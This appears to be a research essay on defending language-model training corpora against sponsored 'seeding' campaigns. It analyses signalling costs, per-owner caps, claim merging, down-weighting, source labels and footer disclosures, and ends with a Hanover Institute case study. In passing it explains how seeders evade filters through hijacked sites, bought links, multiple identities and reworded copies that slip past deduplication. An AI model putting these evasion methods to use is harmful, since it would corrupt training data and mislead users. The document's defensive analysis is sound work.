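The costs may still differ once we count other benefits. Spence counts the returns education can have besides the wage, such as enjoyment or status. An honest advocate usually wants human readers anyway. Suppose a charity and a seeder with no use for readers each consider publishing a $1,000 article, and a place in the corpus is worth $500 to each of them. If the charity's article also brings in $700 in donations, its net cost is $300, so the charity will publish and the seeder won't. But a seeder who also wants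 to persuade readers, as most public relations clients do, benefits from them just as the charity does.

Hiding a sponsor's identity can also make seeding more expensive. If a hidden sponsor has a 10 percent chance of being exposed and would then lose $20,000 in business, hiding adds an expected $2,000 to the cost of the article. Sponsors who publish openly avoid this cost, so it penalizes deception, not seeding itself. It deters only sponsors with a reputation to lose, because a sponsor who can abandon a website and start another under a new name risks very little.

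Spence's model also gives a reason not to set the cost too high. A requirement of 1.1 units costs the more productive workers 0.55 each, and a requirement of 1.9 costs them 0.95. Both separate the groups equally well, so the extra 0.40 is wasted. The less productive workers spend nothing in either case.

If the less productive group is small, even the lower requirement can leave everyone worse off. With no signal, the employer would pay all workers their average value, which is 1.9 if 10 percent are less productive. With a requirement of 1.1, the more productive workers keep 2 − 0.55 = 1.45 after paying for education, and the others get 1. Seeded documents are probably rare on most subjects, so a test of honesty that takes effort to pass could burden honest writers by more than the harm it prevents. The comparison is loose, because a few seeded documents on an obscure subject may do harm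 out of proportion to their number.

Employers in Spence's model see how well people work after hiring them, so they can correct a mistaken belief about education. But a curator rarely finds out which documents came from dishonest sponsors, so a price that fails to separate honest sponsors from dishonest ones could stay in place for years.

### A price favours rich sponsors

A government can easily pay $1,000 for an article, but that is expensive for a neighbourhood association. Suppose one sponsor has $10 million, another has $10,000, and people with no sponsor have written 100,000 documents on the same subject.

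| Price per surviving document | Rich sponsor's documents | Small sponsor's documents | Rich sponsor's share of all the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 5,000,000 | 5,000 | 98% |
| $1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 9% |

The best reply to the objection is that cheap seeding would favour the rich sponsor too, who gets 1,000 times as many documents as the small one at either price. Raising the price therefore doesn't make the contest between sponsors more unequal, but it greatly reduces both sponsors' output relative to that of unpaid writers.

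The reply depends on everyone paying the same price. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a social media company that uses follower counts to identify influential people. Wealthy users can buy followers, while others have to attract them one by one. A rich sponsor may likewise pay less by hiring an agency that already knows the editors. Very small groups may not be able to afford even one article.

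Spending money on a campaign does not guarantee that it will persuade people. The Guardian reports that Israeli officials have begun telling news outlets that the country wasted money on public diplomacy abroad, and the Quincy Institute finds that the new methods have not stopped the loss of public support. This offers little reassurance about models, because people can ignore a campaign they find tiresome, but a model is trained on every document the curator keeps.

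### AI has made original text cheap

If a seeder can generate an original article for 3 cents instead of $1, the filter must let through no more than 3 in 100,000 to keep the price per accepted article at $1,000. Honest advocates use the same tools, so their price, *h*, may fall as well. If both prices fell to $5, the curator would have made seeding cost as much as honest persuasion but deterred almost nobody.

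The curator therefore has to reward work that language models don't make easier. Collecting new data still takes effort, and so does persuading a known expert to sign an article and answer questions about it. It is also hard to attract a human audience that replies, although language models may make one easier to fake, as the effort model showed.

Curators may be able to discover such features by updating their rules. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2021) studies an evaluator who scores people with a weighted sum of their features. Each person spends a limited budget on whichever feature raises the score most per unit spent. The evaluator then sees people's actual outcomes and periodically recalculates the weights from all the data so far.

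Suppose a university finds that applicants whose parents drive expensive cars do better in their studies, and starts to reward expensive cars. Families will rent them for the campus visit, cars will stop predicting success, and the university will drop the rule. If it rewards good school grades instead, students will study harder and do better at university, so it will keep the rule. Under the paper's assumptions, the evaluator eventually learns which features matter, because people's attempts to raise their scores serve as experiments.

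A curator could use the same process to learn whether rewarding citations makes pages more accurate, if someone checked a sample of pages after each update. The method can't reveal hidden sponsors unless the curator finds out who paid for at least some of the pages. Bechavod and colleagues also assume that people make real changes to their features, for example by studying for an exam instead of cheating. They note that deceit would not help the evaluator find the features that matter. A curator couldn't learn from a page with invented references whether real references make writers more accurate.

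### Sponsors can buy readers and links

Suppose a seeder buys 20 links at $50 each, and these give a page the same standing that an honest article earns for $1,000. The curator has made seeding cost as much as honest persuasion, but nobody has read the page. The formula compares only the amounts spent, so it can't show whether the money went toward persuasion.

One answer is that bought attention costs money, which limits its volume, and that some of it reaches real people, like the users who challenged Entorno Diario's promoted posts. A better answer is to give little weight to anything a sponsor can buy without persuading anyone. Milli and colleagues make this point about ranking pages by likes. Likes may predict quality when nobody is trying to game the ranking, but an evaluator who expects gaming should mostly ignore them, even if that loses some useful information.

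The formula must also use what the seeder actually spends. A link from a respected site may take an honest advocate months of work and a hacker almost none. Email spammers exploited the same difference.

### Small publishers pay too

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed requiring senders to spend computing time, rather than money, on each email. Before sending a message, the sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle based on the message, the time and the recipient's address. Solving it might take 10 seconds, and checking the answer a hundredth of a second. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but a spammer sending a million messages would need 10 seconds of computing for each one.

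Dwork and Naor expected some honest senders to need relief from solving puzzles. Recipients could list frequent correspondents, who could then send them messages without solving one. An organization with a legitimate reason to send bulk mail, such as a conference, could pay a trusted agent to solve its puzzles using a secret shortcut.

Twelve years later, Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*. They estimated that making spam unprofitable would require limiting each of a spammer's computers to 2,000 messages a day, with a puzzle that takes about 43 seconds to solve. But spammers also hijack other people's computers. If they controlled a million, keeping spam down to 1 percent of legitimate email would require a limit of 250 messages a day per computer and a puzzle of 346 seconds.

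These limits look generous for the average computer, which sent only about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists. But when Laurie and Clayton examined the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, they found that between 0.6 and 1.6 percent sent too many messages in a day to stay within the limits. Many people switched on their computers only to send email, so hourly limits would have affected between 5 and 13 percent of customers. Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring enough computation to stop spam would also stop too many honest people. A writer for CircleID reports that Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable.

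As Spence's model predicts, the scheme failed because spammers with stolen computers could produce the same signal more easily than honest senders. Seeders who use hacked websites or faked links have the same advantage over a small publisher that has to earn its standing.

In *When Proof of Work Works*, Liu and Camp (2006) replied that the work required should depend on the sender's record. In their simulation, a sender in good standing solves a 10-second puzzle for each message. After the system detects a spam message, the sender's next 14 messages each require 350 seconds of work. If the system detects 99 percent of spam and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest messages, spammers spend 349 seconds per message on average and honest senders spend 52. This meets Spence's condition because dishonest senders must do more work per message than honest ones.

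The scheme can work with a detector that misses much of the spam, as long as it rarely flags honest messages. A message takes much longer to send if the system flagged any of the sender's previous 14. If the detector catches only 30 percent of spam, it has almost certainly flagged at least one of a spammer's last 14 messages, so the spammer's average is still about 348 seconds per message. But if the detector wrongly flags 5 percent of honest messages instead of 1 percent, the honest sender's average rises to about 184 seconds. A curator who kept records of publishers in this way could use a fairly weak test for seeding if it had very few false positives.

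New publishers would suffer most. Liu and Camp start every unknown sender at the high level of computational work because, in the data they cite, more than 95 percent of email from new addresses was malicious. Nobody has shown that most new websites contain seeded text, so treating them the same way would be much harder to defend.

### The social cost of a stricter rule

Milli and colleagues define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that qualified people must incur for the rule to accept them. They prove that, under broad assumptions about costs, an evaluator who becomes more accurate by guarding against gaming always increases this burden. A curator who protects a corpus against strategic seeders in this way therefore also makes acceptance harder for some honest publishers.

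The burden also falls unevenly. Suppose small publishers are as honest as large ones but pay three times as much to show it, because they have no staff to gather references or seek coverage. A rule that costs large publishers an average of $100 costs small ones $300, a gap of $200. A stricter rule that costs large publishers $400 costs small ones $1,200, and the gap grows to $800. Milli and colleagues prove that the gap can grow even when both groups face the same prices, if honest members of one group start with lower scores. They illustrate this with 301,536 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so raising the score needed for a loan increased the extra burden on Black borrowers.

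In that model, honest people know the rule and meet it if acceptance is worth the effort. But most small publishers are not trying to enter a corpus. A local history society won't seek links to satisfy a filter it has never heard of, so its pages will disappear from the corpus. The society may not mind, but a language model trained on that corpus will have less information about the town.

The best reply is to accept less accuracy and make exceptions. Milli and colleagues recommend a rule between one that ignores gaming and one that guards against it as fully as possible. They also suggest tightening the rule gradually, since people take time to learn how to game it. A curator could require little of publishers on subjects that attract few seeders and more on contested ones. Lowering the standard for small publishers is riskier. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh show that rules designed to treat groups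 equally can reduce a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve, although a designer who anticipates people's responses can avoid this.

A price on seeding can also do more good than a price on email. Dwork and Naor regretted that their email puzzles served no purpose except deterrence, whereas money spent on a survey or good reporting at least gives readers something useful, whoever pays for it.

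### Two rival aims

A curator could instead try to remove all the seeding it detects, however much honest text is lost with it. This is the better aim when there is outside evidence of deception, such as false authors. Without such evidence, the limit on any filter applies, and the curator would remove too much honest advocacy. Removal also makes seeding more expensive, since every deleted document lowers *s*. The two aims conflict only when a detector flags a document that looks like honest advocacy. A curator trying to remove all seeding would delete it, while one trying only to raise the cost of seeding would keep it.

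The other alternative is to limit each sponsor's total effect, however much it spends, which directly answers the objection about wealth. With a limit of 100 documents per sponsor, a sponsor with $10 million gets 100 documents instead of 10,000, while one with $10,000 still gets 10.

But a rich sponsor can get around a limit by splitting its campaign among several apparent publishers. Suppose each new identity costs $5,000 to establish and can place 100 documents at $1,000 each. The sponsor then pays $105,000 per identity and can afford 95 of them, so it still places 9,500 documents. If a credible identity costs $400,000, because it needs years of history and staff whom people can contact, the sponsor can afford only 20 identities and 2,000 documents. A limit therefore does little unless new identities are expensive, and a curator who wants to make seeding more expensive should focus more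 on the cost of an identity than on the cost of each article. This also raises the cost for honest newcomers, who have to establish an identity too.

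## Limiting a campaign's weight without deleting its text

Curators already decide how often each document appears in training, so they can keep a campaign's text but give it less weight. This suits campaigns like the Hanover Institute's, which name their sponsor and mix accurate statements with slanted ones. Mistakes also do less harm, because an honest document that is wrongly flagged loses some weight instead of being deleted.

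### Capping what one owner can contribute

To apply a cap, the curator groups documents by owner and sets a maximum, *K*. If an owner has *n* documents on a subject and *n* exceeds *K*, the curator either picks *K* of them or includes each with probability *K*/*n*.

Grouping sites by owner is the hard part. A pipeline that identifies owners by web address would count Clock Tower X's 11 sites as 11 owners, so the curator first has to link them, and a hidden sponsor will try to prevent that.

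A cap also has to apply within a subject. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports that in DCLM, a widely used open corpus, 2 percent of domains have more than about 100 documents each, and together these domains hold 65 percent of the text. A flat cap of 100 documents per domain would cut into all of those sites, including Wikipedia. A cap of 100 documents per domain on one disputed subject would affect far fewer sites, though it would still affect specialists, such as a court that has published 3,000 rulings on land claims. The curator can exempt the court, but then has to decide who else deserves an exemption. Counting words is also safer than counting documents, since a seeder can combine ten articles into one.

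### Merging claims that a campaign restates

Ordinary duplicate removal leaves a thousand differently worded versions of one claim in the corpus. To merge them, a curator could have a language model list the claims in each document, group the claims that mean the same thing, and reduce the weight of documents that mostly repeat the others. If a document makes *C* claims, and claim *j* appears in *k*ⱼ of the campaign's documents, its weight could be

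*w* = (1/*C*) Σⱼ 1/*k*ⱼ.

A report with four claims, two of them new, one shared by 20 reports and one shared by 88, would get a weight of (1 + 1 + 1/20 + 1/88)/4, or about 0.52. A report with no new claims would get a weight close to zero.

Some evidence suggests that rewording makes repetition more effective. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a small model on a new fact. Repeating one sentence taught the model to recite the fact but not necessarily to use it, and eight times as much training on that sentence did not help it apply the fact or combine it with others. Training on 24 differently worded examples worked better. This was a small amount of extra training on a finished model, so pretraining may work differently. If pretraining works the same way, removing exact duplicates leaves reworded copies, the more effective kind of repetition,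 in the data.

Repetition can also outweigh a source's reputation. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting statements from invented sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse the preference. The statements were in the prompt, not in training data.

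A curator should merge only within a single campaign, because agreement between independent writers is evidence that should be kept. The grouping step can also wrongly combine claims that look alike but differ in meaning, such as "no court has convicted" and "no court has found evidence." Computing time is another limit. Gao and colleagues had a language model give each document a topic of two or three words, which took about 1,500 hours on graphics processors, roughly as much as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Listing every claim would take longer, so merging is practical only for disputed subjects or for clusters that someone has already identified.

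### Sampling some text less often

Lowering the sampling weight is the simplest measure. If a campaign has *n* documents, everyone else has *m*, and the curator samples the campaign's documents at a rate *w*, the campaign's share is

*wn*/(*wn* + *m*).

With 100 campaign documents and 900 others, the campaign's share is 10 percent at full weight and 1.1 percent at a weight of 0.1. But if nobody else has written about the subject, *m* is 0 and the share is 100 percent at any weight above 0. Lowering the weight therefore has the least effect in data voids, where seeding seems most likely to work.

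The limit on filters also applies to lower weights. The same inequality holds if *f*(*x*) is the fraction of a document's weight that the curator removes, so the smallest possible loss for honest documents as a group stays the same. But the loss can be spread differently among them. A deletion rule might remove an advocate's only article, whereas down-weighting would keep it in the data with a small weight. The limit doesn't matter when the curator knows which documents belong to the campaign, because the curator can then select them by owner instead of style.

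Quality tiers can increase a campaign's weight. If a pipeline repeats its best tier five times and a campaign's polished reports are in that tier, their weight starts at 5. A curator who sets a weight for a sponsor has to apply it after the repetition.

Gradual weights may also give publishers less reason to keep rewriting their pages than a sharp cutoff does. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models publishers who compete for credit in an AI system's answers. If the closest match takes all the credit, some versions of the game have no stable outcome, so some publisher can always gain by changing a page. Simulations with smoother rules usually reached a stable outcome, but in some cases the rules that produced stability left users and publishers worse off overall.

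### Adding other viewpoints

A curator can also dilute a campaign by adding documents from other people. Bringing those 100 documents down from 10 percent to 1 percent takes 9,000 more, and that many may not exist.

Some of the additional text a curator needs may already be in the crawl. An extractor is a program that pulls the running text out of a page's code, and each open corpus generally uses just one. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, ran three extractors on the same pages and applied the same filters to the results. Only 39 percent of the pages that passed the filters did so under more than one extractor. Combining all three gave up to 71 percent more text, or 58 percent after another round of duplicate removal, with no loss on standard tests. On a subject with little coverage, a curator could try combining extractors before paying anyone to write more.

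Equal amounts of text do not guarantee balanced answers. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes a problem with measuring what models learn from contradictory text. Suppose half the documents give one answer in one form, and the other half give a competing answer in *N* equally common forms. A model that just reproduces those frequencies gives the first answer a probability of 0.5 and each form of the competing answer 0.5/*N*. A campaign with a fixed slogan could therefore supply the most likely single sentence, even if its critics wrote just as much.

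The larger difficulty is deciding which viewpoints to add. On a factual question with a settled answer, adding opposing views makes the corpus worse. A curator who commissions essays to offset a campaign is also choosing which views the model should learn, much as the campaign's organizers did.

### Training with source labels

The measures so far change how much a campaign counts. Metadata conditioning instead tries to teach the model which text comes from where. Gao and colleagues start each training document with the domain name of its website. The model learns to predict the document from this label and the preceding words, but isn't trained to predict the label itself. The last 10 percent of training omits the labels so that the model also works without them. When tested without labels, a model that had them throughout training did worse than an ordinary one, averaging 50.3 on ten tests,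 compared with 55.7 for ordinary training and 56.7 for the full method.

The score of 56.7 matches that of a model trained the ordinary way on 50% more text. Replacing each domain name with a random string gave the same result. The labels seem to help by showing the model which documents belong together, so a curator could give all of a sponsor's sites one label, even a meaningless one.

Later work suggests that such a label should be specific. *Beyond URLs* (2025) finds that only fine-grained labels speed up training. With them, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compares web addresses with quality scores and topics, and finds that adding the address helps a model learn to predict text faster. On this evidence, the sponsor's name would be a better label than "advocacy", which would be too broad.

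These experiments measured general ability and did not test whether a model attributes a contested claim to the right sponsor. It may not, because a model that learns to predict text from labels gets no practice in naming a text's source. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work by Khalifa and colleagues, who put document identifiers after the text so that a model could learn to attribute what it knows. A curator who cares about source laundering should probably try labels both before and after the text, and leave the campaign's text out of the final, unlabelled stage of training.

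A model may also be able to learn which labels to trust. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) found a small version of this. After training on definitions with two tags, one of which marked reliable definitions, the model absorbed new definitions much more readily if they carried the reliable tag. But a campaign that is accurate on most points would earn the same trust, which could then extend to its inaccurate claims. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, warns that someone could exploit what a model has learned about a news source's identity to launder content or suppress it.

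Warnings seem to limit a document's influence less than one would hope. For *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on invented documents, some of which began with a notice that they were meant to make a model believe something false. The models could recognize such documents as untrustworthy when asked, yet training on them still strengthened the false beliefs. The notices, though much stronger than a line about funding, reduced belief only in the most egregious claims.

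Models also rate the reliability of sources in a prompt better than they weigh those sources when answering. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between models' own ratings of sources and the sources' actual reliability, but only 0.089 between actual reliability and how far the models changed their answers. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at weighing sources.

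### Disclosures that text extraction removes

Sponsors usually put the name of whoever paid in a page's footer, and common extraction tools do strip footers.

| Text source | Open corpora that use it | What happens to a footer |
|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | DCLM | Removed when the main-content setting is on, as it is for DCLM |
| Trafilatura | FineWeb, RefinedWeb | Treated as noise |
| jusText | Nemotron-CC | Removed if the text looks like boilerplate |
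| Common Crawl's own plain text | C4, Dolma | More likely to survive extraction |

The manual for Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* has a sample page with a copyright notice in its footer. The notice appears in the output unless the user turns on main-content extraction, which NVIDIA enables by default in its toolkit for building corpora. Trafilatura tries to avoid recurring elements such as headers and footers. A separate program, html_cleaning, has a preset to match a version of Trafilatura and includes the footer among 50 elements to delete along with their contents. jusText is also described as removing footers. According to Li and colleagues, it classifies each block of text by its length, links and common words, so a disclosure in full sentences might survive where a short one would not.

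To keep sponsor disclosures that appear in footers, a curator can take the footer element off Trafilatura's deletion list, as *Settings and customization* explains, or switch off main-content extraction in Resiliparse. But either change would bring in other footer text, and the Resiliparse change would also restore menus. A better way is to take the raw pages from Common Crawl and search their footers separately for phrases such as "on behalf of" or "funded by". The curator can then store the sponsor's name as a field and write it into the document's first line.

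Olmo 3's pipeline deletes repeated passages, including footers that appear on every page of a site. A sponsor's notice in a footer could therefore survive extraction and still be removed at this later step, so the curator should add the sponsor's name after removing duplicates. A search for such notices would still miss those in images or in text that loads by script, and would not identify sponsors who don't disclose their role.

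### Rewarding what a reader can check

All these measures limit a campaign. In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) ask whether a platform could also reward honest improvement. They built their model for answer engines, which search the web and cite pages, not for training.

The players are suppliers, who rewrite pages to win citations, and a platform that answers questions. In each round the suppliers see the platform's last defence and rewrite their pages. The platform then compares each page before and after the rewrite, infers what the suppliers are doing, and adjusts. Page *i* has a quality *q*ᵢ, which the platform can't observe directly, and an amount of manipulation *m*ᵢ, meaning features that attract citations without helping users. Its score is

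*v*ᵢ = *βq*ᵢ − *αm*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ,

where *β* is the weight on quality, *α* is the penalty on manipulation and *b*ᵢ is noise. The chance of a citation is *e*^*v*ᵢ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the candidate pages.

The platform wants to reduce manipulated citations without penalizing good pages. For a small penalty, the suppliers' exposure falls by about *Bα* − ½*Qα*², where *B* and *Q* describe how strongly citations respond. If manipulated pages also tend to be good ones, the penalty does harm of *Hρα*, where *ρ* is the correlation between quality and manipulation and *H* collects the other constants. A last term, ½*γα*², makes strong penalties costly in themselves. Minimizing the total gives the best penalty:

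*α*\* = (*B* − *Hρ*)/(*Q* + *γ*), or 0 if that is negative.

If *B* = 0.3, *H* = 0.5 and *Q* + *γ* = 1, the best penalty is 0.3 when quality and manipulation are unrelated, 0.15 when their correlation is 0.3, and 0 when it is 0.6 or above. This resembles the convergence argument. The more that people who manipulate also produce better pages, the more good content the platform loses by punishing manipulation, until it does best with no penalty. The result is a local approximation that holds everything except the correlation fixed.

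A platform that only penalizes manipulation also gives suppliers no new reason to improve their pages. Xu and colleagues therefore add a reward for each factual claim, number or named citation that a rewrite makes more prominent and that the earlier version supports. In their example, a rewritten page for earphones gets credit for stating battery life, sweat resistance and weight, but none for "industry-leading". The platform subtracts this credit, up to a maximum, from a suspicion score based on known manipulation patterns. It then puts less suspicious pages first and warns the answering model about the patterns, without deleting anything. Xu and colleagues prove that a small reward helps users if checkable content is useful to them and unrelated to manipulation. In their data, the correlation between checkable content and manipulation was between −0.05 and 0.1.

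They tested the mechanism in simulations with three sets of questions and three answering models. Each game ran for five rounds, with five candidate pages per question. The table gives the results for shopping questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| Defence | Exposure removed from rewritten pages | Change from the original pages' exposure | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the model and reorder pages | 2.7% | −2.0% | 0.7 |
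| Reject suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% | −0.6 |
| Delete typical phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% | −1.0 |
| Reward checkable content | 14.4% | +2.2% | 16.6 |

The net score is the sum of the other two columns. Across all nine combinations, the reward mechanism beat the best alternative by 12.1 points on average, with gains ranging from 2.2 to 24.1.

That average is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score can rank having no defence above a defence that removes the whole gain from rewriting. Suppose rewriting raises some pages' exposure from 100 to 120. A defence that returns them to 100 scores 16.7 + 0 = 16.7, while having no defence scores 0 + 20 = 20. The table's figures also imply that, under the reward mechanism, the rewritten pages would have gained about 19 percent in exposure if undefended. Under the other defences they would have gained 1 percent at most, so there was almost no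 gain to remove and those defences could hardly score above zero.

The direct quality ratings are more convincing, though the differences are small. On shopping questions, a language model rated the rewritten pages an average of 0.760 out of 1 under the reward mechanism and 0.741 under the best alternative. The figures were 0.820 and 0.788 for factual accuracy, and 0.520 and 0.515 for the quality of the final answers.

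In further tests, suppliers who knew the rule lowered the mechanism's score, but it stayed well above that of warnings alone. Checking claims against outside pages was riskier, because many unsupported claims went undetected when the attacker created a page to support its fabrications. Comparing a page with its earlier version was safer, but this shows only that a claim isn't new, so an old falsehood can still earn credit.

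A training curator rarely has such a before-and-after pair. Successive crawls could supply some, and Xu and colleagues cite research from the early 2000s in which about 40 percent of web pages changed within a week. But a campaign that publishes hundreds of new pages has no earlier versions to compare. The mechanism must then rely on penalties, which are least effective against good writing. Suppliers must also see that they benefit from the reward, which is harder to see in training than in search, so the curator would at least have to publish the rule.

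### Corpora that advocates offer openly

Advocates could also give developers a labelled collection directly instead of publishing it on the web, as CaML and Sentient Futures plan to do with their stories about animals. The developer may refuse it. For this to work as a policy, a developer would have to require each submission to state the sponsor's name, how the texts were made, what change the sponsor hopes for, and where else the texts have appeared.

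The developer then knows which documents belong to the campaign, something curators of web text almost never know. It can train two small models, one with the collection and one without, and measure the difference before deciding whether to cap the collection, label it, or leave it out of the next model. If it publishes its decisions, users can learn who has tried to influence the model and who has succeeded.

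Sponsors who want to stay hidden won't submit their texts to developers. Submitting is also risky for open sponsors, because a developer that refuses a collection can use it to find and delete copies in its web crawl. Honest advocates might therefore do better by seeding quietly. Developers could promise not to use submissions this way, as long as the texts keep their labels online.

The route also gives developers wide discretion. Staff may favour causes they already like, and a group with money can prepare a larger and better collection. A published cap per sponsor would help reduce the advantage of richer groups, and publishing refusals with reasons would at least let outsiders check for favouritism. However, a developer's consent does not amount to its users' consent, and if a deal is unpublished, users would know no more than they do under covert seeding.

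### One sponsor's 124 reports

The Hanover Institute's first 124 reports are a good test case because their sponsor is public. An operation like the International Burke Institute, where OpenAI found efforts to disguise the operators' Russian origins, would first have to be traced to its sponsor. Suppose a corpus contains the 124 reports and 876 other documents on the same questions.

| Measure | Reports' share of the text | What the model would learn | What it would not learn |
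|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 12.4% | The reports' claims, phrases and favourite sources | Who paid, if extraction drops the footer |
| Cap of 20 reports | 2.2% | Arguments that recur in most reports | Most findings that appear only once |
| Merge repeated claims | Depends on the overlap | Each distinct claim, with roughly equal weight | To treat repetition as confirmation |
| Sampling weight of 0.25 | 3.4% | The same claims, from fewer exposures | No particular claim is ruled out |
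| Add 1,480 other documents | 5.0% | The claims and the replies to them | Which side is right |
| One source label | 12.4% | Which claims belong together | Probably not how to name the source unprompted |
| Sponsor's name in the first line | 12.4% | That the Israeli government funds the publisher | Probably not to discount the claims |

The entries on learning are predictions, since nobody has run this experiment. Merging would have the largest effect here. It would count the point about the lack of a war crimes verdict, which 20 reports make, and the Facebook study, which 88 reports cite, about once each. The institute's analysis of 36 popular videos would keep most of its weight, because few other reports repeat it. A random cap of 20 would have only a 16 percent chance of keeping that analysis. The curator should merge first and cap what remains.

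Neither step corrects the slant, because even one copy of the accurate statement about verdicts can mislead unless other documents supply the context. Rewarding checkable content would not help either, because the reports were new and had no earlier versions.

The curator would then name the sponsor in the first line of each remaining report, and preferably in the claims themselves, as in "the Hanover Institute, which Israel funds, argues that no court has reached a verdict". To test whether a model trained on that wording keeps the attribution, the developer could ask it about war crimes in Gaza without mentioning the institute, and count how often it repeats the claim without naming the source.
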